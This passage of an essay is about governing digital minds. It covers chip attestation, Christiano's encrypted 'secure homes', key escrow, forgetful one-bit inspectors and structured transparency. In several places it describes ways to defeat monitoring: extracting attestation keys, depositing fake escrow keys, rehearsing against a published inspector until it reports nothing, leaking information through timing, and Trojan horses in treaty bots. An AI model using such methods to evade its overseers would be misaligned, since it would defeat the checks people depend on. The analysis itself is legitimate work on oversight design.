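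The owner of a mind host is the person the inspector suspects. He can keep the machine in his own building for as long as he likes, with no guard watching, and he may face prison if the attestation is accurate. If he can afford a server, he can afford another $1,000 to extract the key. He would need to do this only once, and could then send the regulator validly signed reports about an approved program while the same computer, or the one next to it, ran something else. Blaze's forged field also passed inspection, but it relied on a checksum that matched by chance.

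Like Blaze's test, the experiments found faults in particular products. The makers gave up some memory protection for speed and capacity, and they could reverse that choice in chips designed for inspection. A dedicated security module that never puts its keys in ordinary memory would not have the same weakness, but it might have others. A researcher opened an iPhone with $100 of equipment, which suggests that a determined owner would eventually find one.

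As an intermediate solution, CNAS proposes making chips tamper-evident, so that an attempt to open one leaves a permanent mark, and sending inspectors to check for marks. If inspectors visit a random 10% of machines each year and never miss a mark, an owner who has tampered with his machine has a 41% chance of being caught within five years (1 − 0.9^5). If they visit 25% a year, the chance is 76%. That might deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it would be slow to help a mind suffering at thousands of times human speed. Inspections are also practical only for data centres. If 100 million homes and offices had computers able to run a digital mind, visiting 10% of them would take 10 million inspections a year.

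The stronger option is a chip that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. The *flex HEGs memo* calls for something close to this, in which any way of bypassing the check leaves the device permanently inoperable. Losing an expensive accelerator is a sensible penalty for a smuggler. On a mind host, however, self-destruction could kill the occupant unless a snapshot survives elsewhere. It would also give an owner who knew inspectors had arrived a quick way to destroy both the victim and the evidence.

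## Minds sealed by encryption and what their escrowed keys would open

Inspection features in chips fail if the owner can extract the chip's secrets. Cryptography might protect a digital mind from the owner of its computer while relying on much less hardware. In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how to encrypt a digital person so that whoever runs her cannot read her thoughts, alter them or decide what she feels. This is similar to end-to-end encryption, with the computer's owner in place of the messaging company. Nobody has built such a system, so the evidence is theoretical, apart from some measurements of the cryptography it would need.

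Suppose Mia is a digital person who runs on a server that Ben owns. She lives in what Christiano calls a home, a simple virtual environment that she controls completely. She chooses whether to hear visitors and how they appear to her. She can enter virtual worlds that other people run, leave them at once, and pause herself for as long as she likes. To protect this control, she encrypts herself together with the home, gives Ben the encrypted version, and destroys every unencrypted copy she can find. Ben supplies the electricity and passes on messages, but he can see only ciphertext.

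### Computing on encrypted data

Ordinary encryption would protect Mia only while she was switched off, because a computer normally has to decrypt data before calculating with it. Homomorphic encryption removes that need. According to *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016), three cryptographers proposed the idea in 1978, but nobody had a plausible way to do it until Craig Gentry found one in 2009.

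A toy version uses a secret key of 101. To encrypt a bit, Mia picks a multiple of 101 and adds a small odd number for a 1 or a small even number for a 0. To decrypt, she divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. So 714 (7 × 101 + 7) and 409 (4 × 101 + 5) both encrypt a 1.

Ben can add the two numbers without the key. The sum is 1,123, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by the key, so it encrypts 0. If he multiplies them, he gets 292,026, which leaves 35, so it encrypts 1. Adding gives the exclusive-or of the hidden bits, and multiplying gives 1 only if both are 1. These two operations are enough to build any computation, and Ben never learns the result.

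The remainders grow, which eventually causes decryption errors. If Ben multiplies by 409 once more, the answer should still be 1, but the remainder becomes 35 × 5 = 175. That is more than 101, so it wraps round to 74, which is even, and Mia decrypts a 0. Real systems have to refresh their ciphertexts before they reach a similar limit. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one refresh took about 19 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100.

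Encrypted computation also cannot skip unnecessary work, because the computer can't read the data that would show which work is unnecessary. *mmFHE* (2026) describes a system that analyses encrypted radar signals using the same sequence of operations whatever the signals contain. This wastes a lot of computation, but if Mia's server works the same way, Ben can't tell from its activity whether she is asleep or terrified.

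### A program that can keep a secret

With homomorphic encryption alone, Mia couldn't talk to anyone, because her words would come out encrypted. Someone would have to decrypt them, and if Ben had the key, he could decrypt her memories too. Christiano's solution is program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its code reveals as little as possible about how it works.

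Barak gives the example of someone who encrypts all her email and is going on holiday. She writes a program that contains her key, decrypts a message, and displays it only if it concerns one urgent project. She can give an obfuscated version to a colleague, who can run it but cannot extract the key or read the rest of her mail.

In 2001 Barak and six others proved that no method can hide everything in this way for every program. Cryptographers have since concentrated on a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees only that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. This is enough for many purposes, though not all, and each use needs its own proof. Christiano sketches his construction but leaves the proof as "an easy exercise for the reader", and warns that such confidence is often misplaced in cryptography.

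### How the controller advances a mind

The obfuscated program that runs Mia is called the controller, and it contains a secret key. Between moments, Ben's server stores an encrypted and signed snapshot of her. To advance her by one step, Ben gives the controller the snapshot and any new input, such as a visitor's greeting. The controller then does the following:

1. It checks the signature on the snapshot and stops if the signature is wrong.
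2. It decrypts the snapshot to recover Mia's state.
3. It computes her next state from the current one and the input, along with anything she wants to say.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state.
5. It gives Ben the new snapshot and her words.

The third step is (S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t]), where S[t] is her state at step t and C is the program that simulates her and her home. Her unencrypted state exists only inside the obfuscated program. If Ben changes a single bit of the snapshot, the signature no longer matches and the controller will not run it.

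Christiano acknowledges that Ben can still run several copies of Mia, rewind her to an old snapshot, or kill her by switching off the server. Rewinding is especially dangerous because it makes her forget each attempt, so Ben can try a billion approaches until one persuades her to reveal a secret, or even her own source code. Christiano concludes that she would be safe from the worst abuses but could not trust the basic nature of her reality.

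To stop rewinding, he adds a small piece of trusted hardware with its own key and a counter. Suppose Mia is at step 500 and Ben wants to say hello. The chip signs "hello, 500" and moves its counter to 501. The controller accepts the greeting because the number matches her step. If Ben later restores the snapshot from step 500 and tries a threat, the chip will sign the threat with a later number, so the controller will reject it. To make a permitted copy, Mia names a second chip, which keeps count for the copy.

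As described, the counter does not prevent exact repetition. Ben has kept the signed greeting, so he can run the same moment again as often as he likes. Philosophers dispute whether repeating a painful moment creates more suffering, but if it does, the counter does not prevent that suffering. The counter also makes backups much less useful. If Ben's server burns down, someone who restores Mia's backup from last week must feed it every signed input she has received since, in order, before she can continue.

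The arrangement depends on one chip in Ben's possession, and researchers have extracted keys from commercial processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. Christiano suggests a simpler device that holds two secrets and will reveal either one but not both. Each step of Mia's life would use 100 of these devices. The controller converts the new input into a string of 100 bits, and each bit determines which secret Ben must reveal from one device. To repeat a step with a different input, Ben would need a different string, and therefore both secrets from at least one device. If Mia received new input every second, she would use 8.64 million devices a day. Christiano also outlines a version that requires a quantum computer but no trusted manufacturer. He gives it at least 85% odds of working, though it would need some new ideas.

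Even if the counter works, Mia's home could have an ordinary software bug. An attacker could send it trillions of malicious messages until one made it release her code. Christiano thinks that with modern software engineering this would be fatal unless the home was extremely simple. Someone might also break the cryptography decades later, and a snapshot that Ben saved today would still contain a complete person.

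### What sealing a mind would cost

Christiano guesses that obfuscating Mia and her entire home would slow her down by a factor of around 10 billion. He would therefore obfuscate only a small controller and do most of her thinking under homomorphic encryption, which he guesses will eventually slow computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. It might be possible to reduce the slowdown further because brain simulation is such a specific task, and because Ben can know that his server is simulating a brain as long as he learns nothing about what is in it. Christiano would not be surprised if the total slowdown fell to a factor of two, but he thinks 10 or 10,000 is also plausible, which is too wide a range to be much use as a forecast.

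In a recent study by You et al., Llama-3-8B, a small language model by current standards, took 94.5 seconds on one H100 chip and 25.3 seconds on eight to make one pass over 128 encrypted tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The paper gives no time for the same pass without encryption, but it would probably take 5 to 10 milliseconds on one H100, because the chip has to read about 16 gigabytes of model weights from memory, which takes about 5 milliseconds at its published speed. Encryption would then slow the pass down by a factor of roughly 10,000 to 20,000.

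The table shows what these factors would mean for Mia if one H100 could run her at ordinary speed without encryption.

| Slowdown | Basis | Time to run one second of Mia's life on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Christiano's most hopeful case | 2 seconds |
| 100 to 1,000 | His guess for homomorphic encryption in the long run | 2 to 17 minutes |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | Estimate from the 2026 measurement | 3 to 6 hours |
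| 10 billion | His guess for obfuscating everything | 317 years |

Better software is quickly reducing the time that encrypted computation takes. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, completed a pass of the same length in 366 seconds on one H100, compared with 1,652 seconds using an earlier method. But these figures probably understate the time needed to run a sealed mind, because their system encrypts only the user's text and leaves the model's weights readable. If Mia's memories and character were in the weights, Ben could read them.

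The timed passes also process all 128 tokens together, whereas Mia's thoughts would have to come one after another. *Cachemir* (2026), which generates text under encryption step by step, gives its total times in hours. *Rosemary* (2026) reports that encrypted computation also needs 1,000 to 100,000 times the usual memory, and that Llama-3-8B can require about 112 terabytes.

Obfuscation is much further from being usable. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) write in *Diamond iO* that it "remains far from practical", although they make one of its steps much more efficient. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter about the same research effort, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If the circuit takes four bits of input, it has only 16 possible inputs, and anyone could list all its outputs by hand. PSE, a research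 group at the Ethereum Foundation, set a target of at least 64 input bits for the third quarter in its 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*. Mia's controller would have to accept a snapshot of an entire mind, or at least check a proof that another computer had processed one correctly.

Trusted hardware greatly reduces the overhead of obfuscation. In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) keep a secret key in a tamper-proof chip and report very small overheads on a standard test circuit with just six logic gates. But the owner of a mind host could attack that chip, and a government that wanted escrow would know which key to ask for.

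The design closest to Christiano's comes from work on blockchains. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, combine one general-purpose obfuscated circuit with homomorphic encryption and short proofs that a computation was correct. Several parties can create the circuit together, and it stays secure if at least one of them is honest. If Mia's controller were built this way, nobody would ever need to have her key. A law requiring key escrow would have to forbid that arrangement or make the parties produce a copy of the key for the government.

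### Escrowing the controller's key

Suppose the law requires an escrow agent to hold a copy of the controller's key, so that inspectors with a warrant can find out whether Ben is mistreating Mia. In the scheme Christiano describes, the agent needs only that key to decrypt any snapshot of Mia taken from Ben's server. He can then read her memories, her private conversations and everything else about her.

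He could also alter Mia, for example by removing her memory of a crime she witnessed or making her fond of the governing party, then encrypt and sign the result. When Ben next runs the controller, the signature passes the check because it is genuine. The counter does not stop this either, because it tracks inputs, not Mia's state. She would carry on from the altered snapshot without noticing a gap. With escrowed messages, a corrupt agent could forge a message from Ana, but here he could make Mia sincerely believe what he wrote.

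A much better design would use two keys, a reading key that decrypts snapshots and a signing key that marks new ones as genuine. If the agent holds only the reading key, he can't alter the Mia on Ben's server, because her controller will reject anything without a valid signature. Any law that mandates escrow should require this design.

It does not prevent copying. The agent has Mia's complete state and can load it into ordinary emulation software with no signature check, counter or home, instead of her controller. The copy would wake with all of Mia's memories in surroundings he controls. He needs the program that advances her state, but he can probably get it easily if many digital people use the same emulation software. Mia could hide part of herself in the program instead of the snapshot, but then inspectors could not read that part.

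| Key held by the agent | What he can do to the Mia on Ben's server | Can he run a copy elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Both keys | Edit her without her noticing | Yes |
| Reading key only | Nothing | Yes |
| Signing key only | Replace her with another mind, if the encryption key is public | No |

Escrowing less information would be safer. The controller could keep a record of what reached Mia's senses, encrypt it separately from her brain state, and give the agent only the key to the record. Inspectors could then discover, without obtaining a runnable copy of her, that Ben had shut her in a burning room. But they would miss any suffering that began inside her mind, and the record would still contain extremely private information.

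### A stolen message and a stolen person

If a thief breaks into the escrow agency and takes the keys to a year of Ana's messages, he learns what she wrote, and she could lose a job or a marriage as a result. But Ana can change her key and warn her friends, and after that he can't read anything new.

Suppose the thief takes Mia's reading key and a year of hourly backups. He then has 8,760 snapshots, each of Mia at a slightly different age, and he can start as many copies of each as he has computers to run them. If Mia moves to a controller with a new key, her later snapshots will be safe, but the move won't free the copies he has already decrypted, because they no longer depend on any key.

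Detection comes too late for the same reason. The hackers who stole Microsoft's signing key had access to some email accounts for at least six weeks. If a stolen copy of Mia ran a thousand times faster than a human, she would live through about 115 years in six weeks.

A phone can limit this kind of damage by erasing its old keys, but Mia's controller cannot. Its key is part of a fixed program, and Ben may have kept a copy of that program along with the old snapshots. Freeing the stolen copies would require finding the computers they were running on, which would mean searching mind hosts. A break-in at the escrow agency could therefore create more captives of the kind inspectors were looking for.

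### When the seal hides a victim

Christiano designed the secure home for someone who wants to live in it, but an abuser could use the same cryptography. Suppose Carl gets hold of an unprotected copy of Mia. He writes a home in which he controls everything, obfuscates her and the home together, and destroys the original. If inspectors seize his server, they can't tell whether the program contains a tortured person, a contented one or no one. Carl may refuse to help, or he may be dead. Police who can't read Ana's messages can still question Ben, but Mia is the only witness to her suffering, and inspectors can't question her.

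The occupant of a secure home might herself abuse minds that she runs there. Christiano wants her to be free to do whatever she likes with the computers in her home, and suggests that these could be quite powerful without adding much to the cost of running her. He mentions teraflops (trillions of operations a second). If a humanlike mind needs 10^15 operations a second, a one-teraflop computer would run one at a thousandth of normal speed, and might run a small animal's mind at full speed. Bostrom and Shulman's monitoring proposition was supposed to prevent such abuse, but an inspector could not reach it inside a secure home.

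At present, though, sealing a mind would add little to what an abuser can already do. Carl could run Mia unencrypted at full speed on a disconnected computer in his cellar. If he sealed her with 2026 methods, the extra computation would slow her so much that he could torture her for only one second every few hours. Sealing would help him mainly if he had to rent somebody else's computer, or if inspectors found his. If sealing ever took almost no extra computation, most abusers would probably do it as a precaution, and the case for compulsory access would be much stronger.

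Escrow would still not work against Carl unless the government could make him use a registered controller. He could deposit a key that decrypts nothing, much as Blaze got a Clipper chip to accept a forged field. Inspectors could test each key by decrypting a snapshot, but they would then be copying every law-abiding person to catch him.

An inspection before sealing would avoid some of this. A regulator could examine the program for Mia's home and confirm that she, rather than Ben, controls her surroundings and can pause herself or call for help. The regulator could then be one of the parties that create the controller, and nobody would need to keep a key. This would protect Mia from her host, but it wouldn't protect any minds she might create years after the inspection.

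### If computers cannot be secured

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the dangers of emulating human brains are strongly connected to the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if computer owners can keep control of their processor time, but think it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal.

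Stolen computing power would also help someone who steals digital people. A thief who wants to run a thousand copies of Mia at ordinary speed needs about a thousand expensive chips. If he has to buy them, the cost limits what he can do, and the purchase may attract attention. If he can take over other people's computers, he could turn one stolen snapshot into thousands of captives at almost no cost. An inspection hook that let outsiders control every mind host could give him the computers as well as the keys.

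Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same test to openness. Publishing emulation technology should make it safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour the optimistic view and recommend open scientific methods and open-source software. Publication would let honest outsiders look for mistakes in a controller like Mia's, but a thief who found one first could use it on every snapshot he had saved.

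Their paper is an argument about possible futures, written before Salt Typhoon, the theft of Microsoft's key, and the recent attacks on trusted hardware. Those events are a reason to doubt the optimistic view for the large, complicated systems in use today. They are weaker evidence about a small controller that does one job, because nobody has built one to attack. If computers remain easy to break into, escrow will be at its most dangerous, but thieves will also kidnap more minds, and inspectors will have more reason to want access.

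## Inspections that report only a count or a verdict

An escrow agent who only wants to know whether Ben mistreats Mia, a digital mind, still gets everything he needs to run a copy of her. Supporters of inspection can reply that the computer should release only the answer. A thief who broke into the inspectorate could then steal only verdicts, not copies of minds. Police who tap a telephone rarely have this option, because they want the conversation itself as evidence.

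### The inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to a private computer but would forget what it saw once it had reported whether a crime was under way. Its source code could be public, so that everyone involved could verify how it works. A human inspector, such as a police officer who has read Ana's diary, cannot choose to forget what they saw.

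Bostrom and Shulman cite two earlier works for the idea. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how two countries that distrust each other could monitor a treaty. Each would supply copies of a mind it trusted, and the copies would work in joint teams. An open-source program would protect each team from tampering. All members of a team would inspect the same feeds, and each could independently alert the outside world to a violation. Their messages would be public, and short enough to leave no room for codes. The system would regularly reset the monitors to an earlier saved state, so a country could admit them without fearing that what they learned would help someone attack it.

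Shulman's teams contain minds with opposing loyalties, so a monitor who wanted to lie would have to get past a colleague who wanted to expose him. A single inspector working for one government offers no such protection. Shulman also noted that with a monitor for every resident, a government could enforce a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

In *The Age of Em* (2016; Bostrom and Shulman cite pp. 171–174), Hanson imagines an economy of emulated human brains. Short-lived copies, called spurs, do most of the work and retire or end by the end of the workday. A police spur could study private information and report only the legal violations it found. Hanson also describes a "safe" that holds two copies and returns a single bit, yes or no.

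*Bits Of Secrets*, a post on Hanson's blog, explains how such a safe would work. Suppose Ana wants Ben to stay away from a party because his former girlfriend will be there, but doesn't want to tell him the reason. A computer copies both of them into a sealed box. Ana's copy explains the reason, Ben's copy decides whether it is a good one, and the computer releases that yes or no answer and erases the box. The original Ben learns that he would agree if he knew what Ana knows. The post also imagines a suspect using the box to prove to investigators that he has no stolen goods, which is close to an inspection of a mind host.

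The box can still leak information. Ben's copy could pass on extra information through the length of the conversation or by stating how confident he is. If the two copies looked something up, outsiders might work out which sources they had used, because those sources would now open faster. The post therefore recommends running every box for a standard time, giving each the same wide set of sources, and releasing only one bit. Ana's copy might also threaten Ben's, so an independent judge who could void the result would join them. An inspector would need similar rules, since spending ten minutes on most machines and three hours on Mia's would reveal something about her whatever the verdict.

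### Trusting a mind with full access

Public source code is less reassuring for a mind than for an ordinary program. A specialist can read a few thousand lines of an ordinary program and work out what they do. The code of an emulated brain describes how the neurons operate, but the brain's motives depend on a vast number of connection strengths that nobody knows how to read. Shulman relies more on testing, which could include staged situations and direct observation of the mind's software.

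Bostrom and Shulman recognise a version of this problem when they discuss "treaty bots", AIs that enforce agreements. If two parties build one together, the arrangement fails if one party hides a "Trojan horse" in it that the other cannot detect. They suggest that the less sophisticated party could design the bot and the more sophisticated one could inspect it. For mind hosts, that might mean that a civil liberties group builds the inspector and the government agrees to accept it. This would work only if the group could build a good enough inspector.

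Publishing the inspector also helps criminals practise evading it. Carl, who is torturing a digital mind, can download the inspector, run it on his own machine, and keep changing his disguise until it reports no crime. Blaze's forged field worked in much the same way, because Ana could test her guesses on her own card before sending one. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies of a mind would let experimenters find its psychological weaknesses and perfect attacks that work on every copy. A national inspectorate of copies of one inspector would be very vulnerable to such attacks. Using several different inspectors, or changing the questions with each visit, would make Carl's task harder, but owners could verify less in advance.

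An owner also cannot easily confirm that the inspector has forgotten the visit, because the inspectorate could copy the inspector, memories included, just before erasing it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is a modest working example of a system meant to forget. It sends a user's data to a dedicated server that is supposed to keep nothing after replying. *The future of Siri*, a post on a cryptography blog, says that this design prevents data from lingering "in theory", and finds the details vague now that Apple has extended the service to Google's hardware.

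Even an inspector that really does forget what it saw destroys the record that overseers need. Reviewers found the FBI's improper searches of Americans' messages by examining what analysts had searched for. If an inspector wrongly clears Carl and then forgets why, nobody can review the decision. If it wrongly accuses Ben, a court could hardly convict him on a single "yes", so officials would have to return and look for themselves.

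False accusations could therefore undo much of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors check 100 million mind hosts, of which 1,000 hold a victim. If they detect 99% of the real cases and wrongly accuse one innocent host in 1,000, they will accuse 990 hosts correctly and about 100,000 wrongly, so fewer than 1% of the accused hosts would hold a victim. If each accusation led to a full readout, officials would hold copies of about 100,000 minds that nobody had harmed. Reducing the false alarms to one in a million would cut that to about 100, so a narrow inspection needs a very accurate inspector.

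### Answers from cryptography

Cryptography might provide some answers without an inspector. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel 2021) surveys several methods for using data while keeping it confidential. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a mathematical statement is true without revealing anything else. Secure multiparty computation lets any number of people compute a result from their combined inputs while keeping each person's input secret.

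A regulator could use secure multiparty computation to check a copy cap. Suppose the law allows 15 copies of Mia, and Ben, Carl and a third host, Dana, run 3, 5 and 4 of them. None wants to reveal their number. Each host splits their number into three parts, chosen at random except that the last two digits of their sum must equal the true number. Ben could split his 3 into 41, 87 and 75, which add up to 203. Each host then sends one part to each of three offices.

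| Host | True number | Sent to office A | Sent to office B | Sent to office C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 3 | 41 | 87 | 75 |
| Carl | 5 | 12 | 60 | 33 |
| Dana | 4 | 90 | 9 | 5 |
| Last two digits of the total | 12 | 43 | 56 | 13 |

The offices publish 43, 56 and 13, which add up to 112. The last two digits show that the hosts run 12 copies altogether, which is within the cap. Even if two of the offices pooled the numbers they received, they couldn't work out Ben's number. But Carl could lie by splitting up a 2 instead of a 5, and the method would hide his lie as well as it hides Ben's honest answer.

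Andrew Trask, Garfinkel and their co-authors have a framework that helps to sort out what such a system does and doesn't achieve. They use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that let people use information for an agreed purpose without exposing it for others. It has five parts, which would apply to an inspection of Ben's server roughly as follows:

- Input privacy means that the people running the inspection do not see Mia's thoughts.
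- Output privacy means that they cannot work backwards from the answers to her thoughts.
- Input verification means that the inspector examined Ben's real server and not a decoy.
- Output verification means that the answer came from the agreed inspection program.
- Flow governance means that the agreed parties control who may ask what, and nobody can change the rules alone.

The calculation with three offices protects input privacy well but does badly on input verification. Key escrow fails on input privacy because the agent can read everything. The inspector that forgets is meant to provide both kinds of privacy, but Bostrom and Shulman say much less about who would choose its questions.

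Functional encryption, another method Garfinkel describes, comes closest to a key that reveals only an answer. Someone with a special key can perform one calculation on encrypted data and read only the result. An inspector's key might show whether Mia is in severe pain, but a thief could not use it to copy her. However, in the usual schemes, whoever issues the special keys has a master key that can produce one for any calculation, including one that reveals everything. Several parties could share control of the master key, which would help for the same reasons it helped Clipper. The method also needs a program that can recognise pain in the state of a mind, and nobody knows how to write one.

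Garfinkel lists the inefficiency of computing on confidential data among the limits of these methods, and thinks it premature to predict that any of them will transform society as earlier cryptography did. Most of his text dates from 2017, but the recent measurements of encrypted language models give little reason to disagree with him about inefficiency. Bostrom and Shulman cite his report for the danger that wider use of cryptography could also make some things easier to hide.

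Governments are interested in privacy-enhancing technologies anyway. For *Implications of Emerging Privacy Enhancing Technologies for UK Surveillance Policy*, Balston, Oswald and colleagues (2022) consulted Britain's intelligence agencies and the office that oversees them, and found possible uses in acquiring data and requesting information. Public trust may be harder to obtain. In *Exploring Design and Governance Challenges in the Development of Privacy-Preserving Computation*, Agrawal, Binns and colleagues (2021) describe these technologies as relatively novel, complex and opaque, so most people whose computers were inspected would have to take an expert's word that the inspection revealed only its answer.

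### A key, a count and a sealed inspector

The table compares three designs on the dangers best known from the history of wiretapping and escrow. The sealed inspector has full access but can send out only one bit per visit.

| Danger | Master key that reads memory | Signed count of instances | Sealed inspector with a one-bit answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | The thief can copy every mind whose data he obtains | The thief can read or forge totals | The thief gets verdicts, unless he can replace the inspector |
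| Abuse by officials | An official can read anything for any reason | An official learns little beyond where minds run and how many | An official can ask an improper question and get a short answer |
| Mission creep | A new purpose needs no technical change | A new purpose usually needs a new measurement | A new purpose needs only a new question |

If the government had a 1% chance each year of losing the master key, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of losing it at least once in 50 years would be about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). Given the record of break-ins, 3% a year might be a fairer guess for a system that foreign intelligence services want to enter, and that would raise the 50-year chance to about 78%.

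The key that signs the counts could be just as easy to steal, and its chance of loss over 50 years would also be about 39%. But the theft would do far less harm, because the thief wouldn't obtain anyone's mind. He could help owners hide extra copies until the regulator noticed and replaced the key.

A sealed inspector that gives one yes-or-no answer a day releases at most 365 bits a year. If recording the state of a mind takes 10^15 bits (another illustrative figure), someone who could collect only the answers would need about 2.7 trillion years to copy it. This protects against theft far better than the master key does.

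The improvement depends on nobody changing the inspector. The government will need to correct mistakes in it, so there must be a key for approving new versions. Someone who stole that key could install an inspector that sends out everything it reads, and a 1% chance of theft each year would bring back the 39% risk of the worst outcome. A separate piece of hardware that can pass only one bit a day would enforce the limit even if the inspector were malicious. The approval key must not allow changes to that hardware, and somebody has to stop Ben or a corrupt official from bypassing it.

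### A short answer to any question

Restricting an inspection to short answers does not restrict what the official may ask. If he may ask once a day whether the next digit of Mia's 128-bit encryption key is a 1, he will have the whole key in 128 days. Thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one individual among 8 billion.

Honest inspections reveal much less than the maximum because their answers are predictable. If the true answer is "yes" on one day in 1,000, and each day is independent of the others, daily answers carry an average of about 0.011 bits of information each, or about four bits a year. An official who chose questions to extract secrets could get up to 365 bits a year.

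Mission creep requires even fewer bits per person. A government with 100 million digital citizens could ask every inspector on the same day whether the occupant opposed the ruling party. The one-bit answers would give the government a complete list of its opponents.

One possible restraint is a quota. In *Search and Seizure Budgets*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson propose limiting how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period, in addition to the usual requirement that each one have a good reason. A budget of ten questions per mind each year would protect Mia's encryption key but not her politics, which one question could reveal. A national budget of 10,000 inspections would stop the government from compiling its list of opponents, but it would also stop a regulator from enforcing a copy cap, which requires an answer from every machine.

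Fixing the question is probably the more useful limit. The legislature could set the inspector's question publicly and require several independent bodies to approve any change. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, a forum post, proposes using the same technique on governments. A purpose-built machine would examine a surveillance system and reveal only whether it targeted the suspects named in warrants. The post overstates its case when it says that if a government refuses, "the refusal tells you everything the audit would have," since an innocent agency might reasonably distrust the machine. But keeping answers short doesn't prevent someone from changing the question, and a machine that confirmed which question each inspector had received would address that weakness.

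### Proving that nobody else is there

The signed count looks like the safest of the three designs, but it may not stay narrow. Ben can prove that he is running three declared minds by letting the regulator check those three, but a copy cap also requires him to prove that he isn't running a fourth.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main challenges for treaties on AI. Someone can show that a thing exists by producing it, but to show that it is absent, they have to account for every place it could be.

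Undeclared minds are hard to rule out on a large computer because they could use a very small share of its capacity. Suppose Ben's data centre performs 10^18 operations a second and a humanlike mind needs 10^15, the same uncertain figure as before. His three declared minds use 0.3% of the capacity. If the regulator can explain 99% of the data centre's computation, the remaining 1% could still run ten more such minds. A mind slowed to a thousandth of human speed would use one millionth of the capacity, too little to notice in the electricity bill.

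Testing memory works better than testing speed, because a slowed mind still has to be stored somewhere. Suppose a server has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and the declared minds occupy 300. The regulator sends 700 gigabytes of random numbers to fill the rest, then asks for a short result that depends on all of them. If Ben has kept a hidden mind of 100 gigabytes in memory, the server must discard some of the random numbers and can't produce the right result. The regulator learns nothing about Ben's other data. But Ben must move that data elsewhere and stop his other work during the test, and he could move the hidden mind too. The regulator would therefore have to test every disk and computer that Ben's server can reach. The test also assumes that the 300 declared gigabytes hold only the declared minds, which someone must check.

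Harack and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliable digital verification usually requires looking at the "whole stack", meaning every layer of a computer from the chips to the programs. If Ben had altered the firmware beneath his operating system, the operating system's count of minds would be worthless, just as Vodafone's list of running programs left out the intruders' software. Chip attestation could cover some of those layers if Ben could not extract the chip's key.

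So a regulator who starts by counting minds ends up wanting some view of everything else on the machine, including Ben's business records, his customers' files and, on a government computer, perhaps military plans. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. A state has to reveal information to show that it is keeping an agreement, but it believes that doing so makes it less secure. They consider this the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

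They still think that, with a serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres within a few years, even when governments were using AI for secret work. In one scheme, countries would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and send the confidential checking to a separate data centre that all sides had verified. For mind hosts, this would combine the count with something like the sealed inspector. The checking system would need access to the rest of the machine, but only its answer would leave.

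This is good evidence that an inspection can give officials a narrow answer without exposing everything to them. The evidence is weaker for the private computers that Bostrom and Shulman want society to monitor, because a treaty might cover a limited number of large sites with guards and engineers, whereas digital minds could eventually run on ordinary computers in millions of homes.

### When the mind inspected is the one at risk

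Police tap a suspect's telephone to find out what he is doing, and may use what he says against him. In an inspection of a mind host, Ben may be the suspect and Mia the person the inspector has come to protect. Such an inspection is more like a doctor examining an injured child, or an official visiting a prison to speak with the inmates. Mia might ask for the visit, and the inspector would have no reason to hide from her. It could tell her afterwards what it had reported.

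Mia's consent would make an inspection much easier to justify, but it may be hard to interpret. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They add that consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult, particularly if somebody engineered the consent. Ben could alter Mia so that she refused every inspector or sincerely praised him while he mistreated her. If she refused an inspection, that might be her considered wish or a result of the abuse.

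One answer would be to consult an earlier Mia. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that saved states of a mind could review later changes to it and approve or veto them. A court might wake a snapshot from before Mia moved to Ben's server and ask whether she would want an inspection now. This would respect her judgement as it was before Ben had any control over it. But it would also create a second Mia, who might have to hear about the first one's torture. The court would then need to decide what happened to the second Mia.

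Mia might also have good reasons to object. The inspector has full access, so it would examine her memories and private thoughts before forgetting them. Bostrom and Shulman think that a very capable AI could conceivably violate someone's privacy "merely by thinking", for example by working out her inner thoughts from her public behaviour. If that is right, forgetting limits the damage but does not undo the violation.

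American law on searches is divided in a similar way. In *United States v. Place* (1983) the Supreme Court said that a trained dog's sniff of a traveller's luggage was not a search, partly because it reveals only whether the bag contains drugs. That reasoning favours inspections that report only a yes or no. But in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) the court held that police who took a drug dog onto a suspect's porch had carried out a search, even though the dog's response was just as limited, because they had physically intruded on his property.

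Brennan-Marquez and Tutt (2017) argue that this test of intrusion concerns official conduct that a reasonable person would find highly offensive or degrading. On that view, a short report cannot by itself justify an inspection. Looking through all of Mia's thoughts would be far more intrusive than standing on her porch, but she might prefer it to staying with Ben, and a reasonable person in her position might find it more degrading if officials refused to look.

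Mia can't leave Ben's server unless he lets her, whereas Ana can stop using a telephone if she thinks the police are listening. A company that withdraws from a country with an inspection law may also take its digital minds with it. Mia's confinement strengthens the case for sending someone to check on her, but it is also a reason for tighter limits on the inspector, because she can't avoid one who abuses his access.

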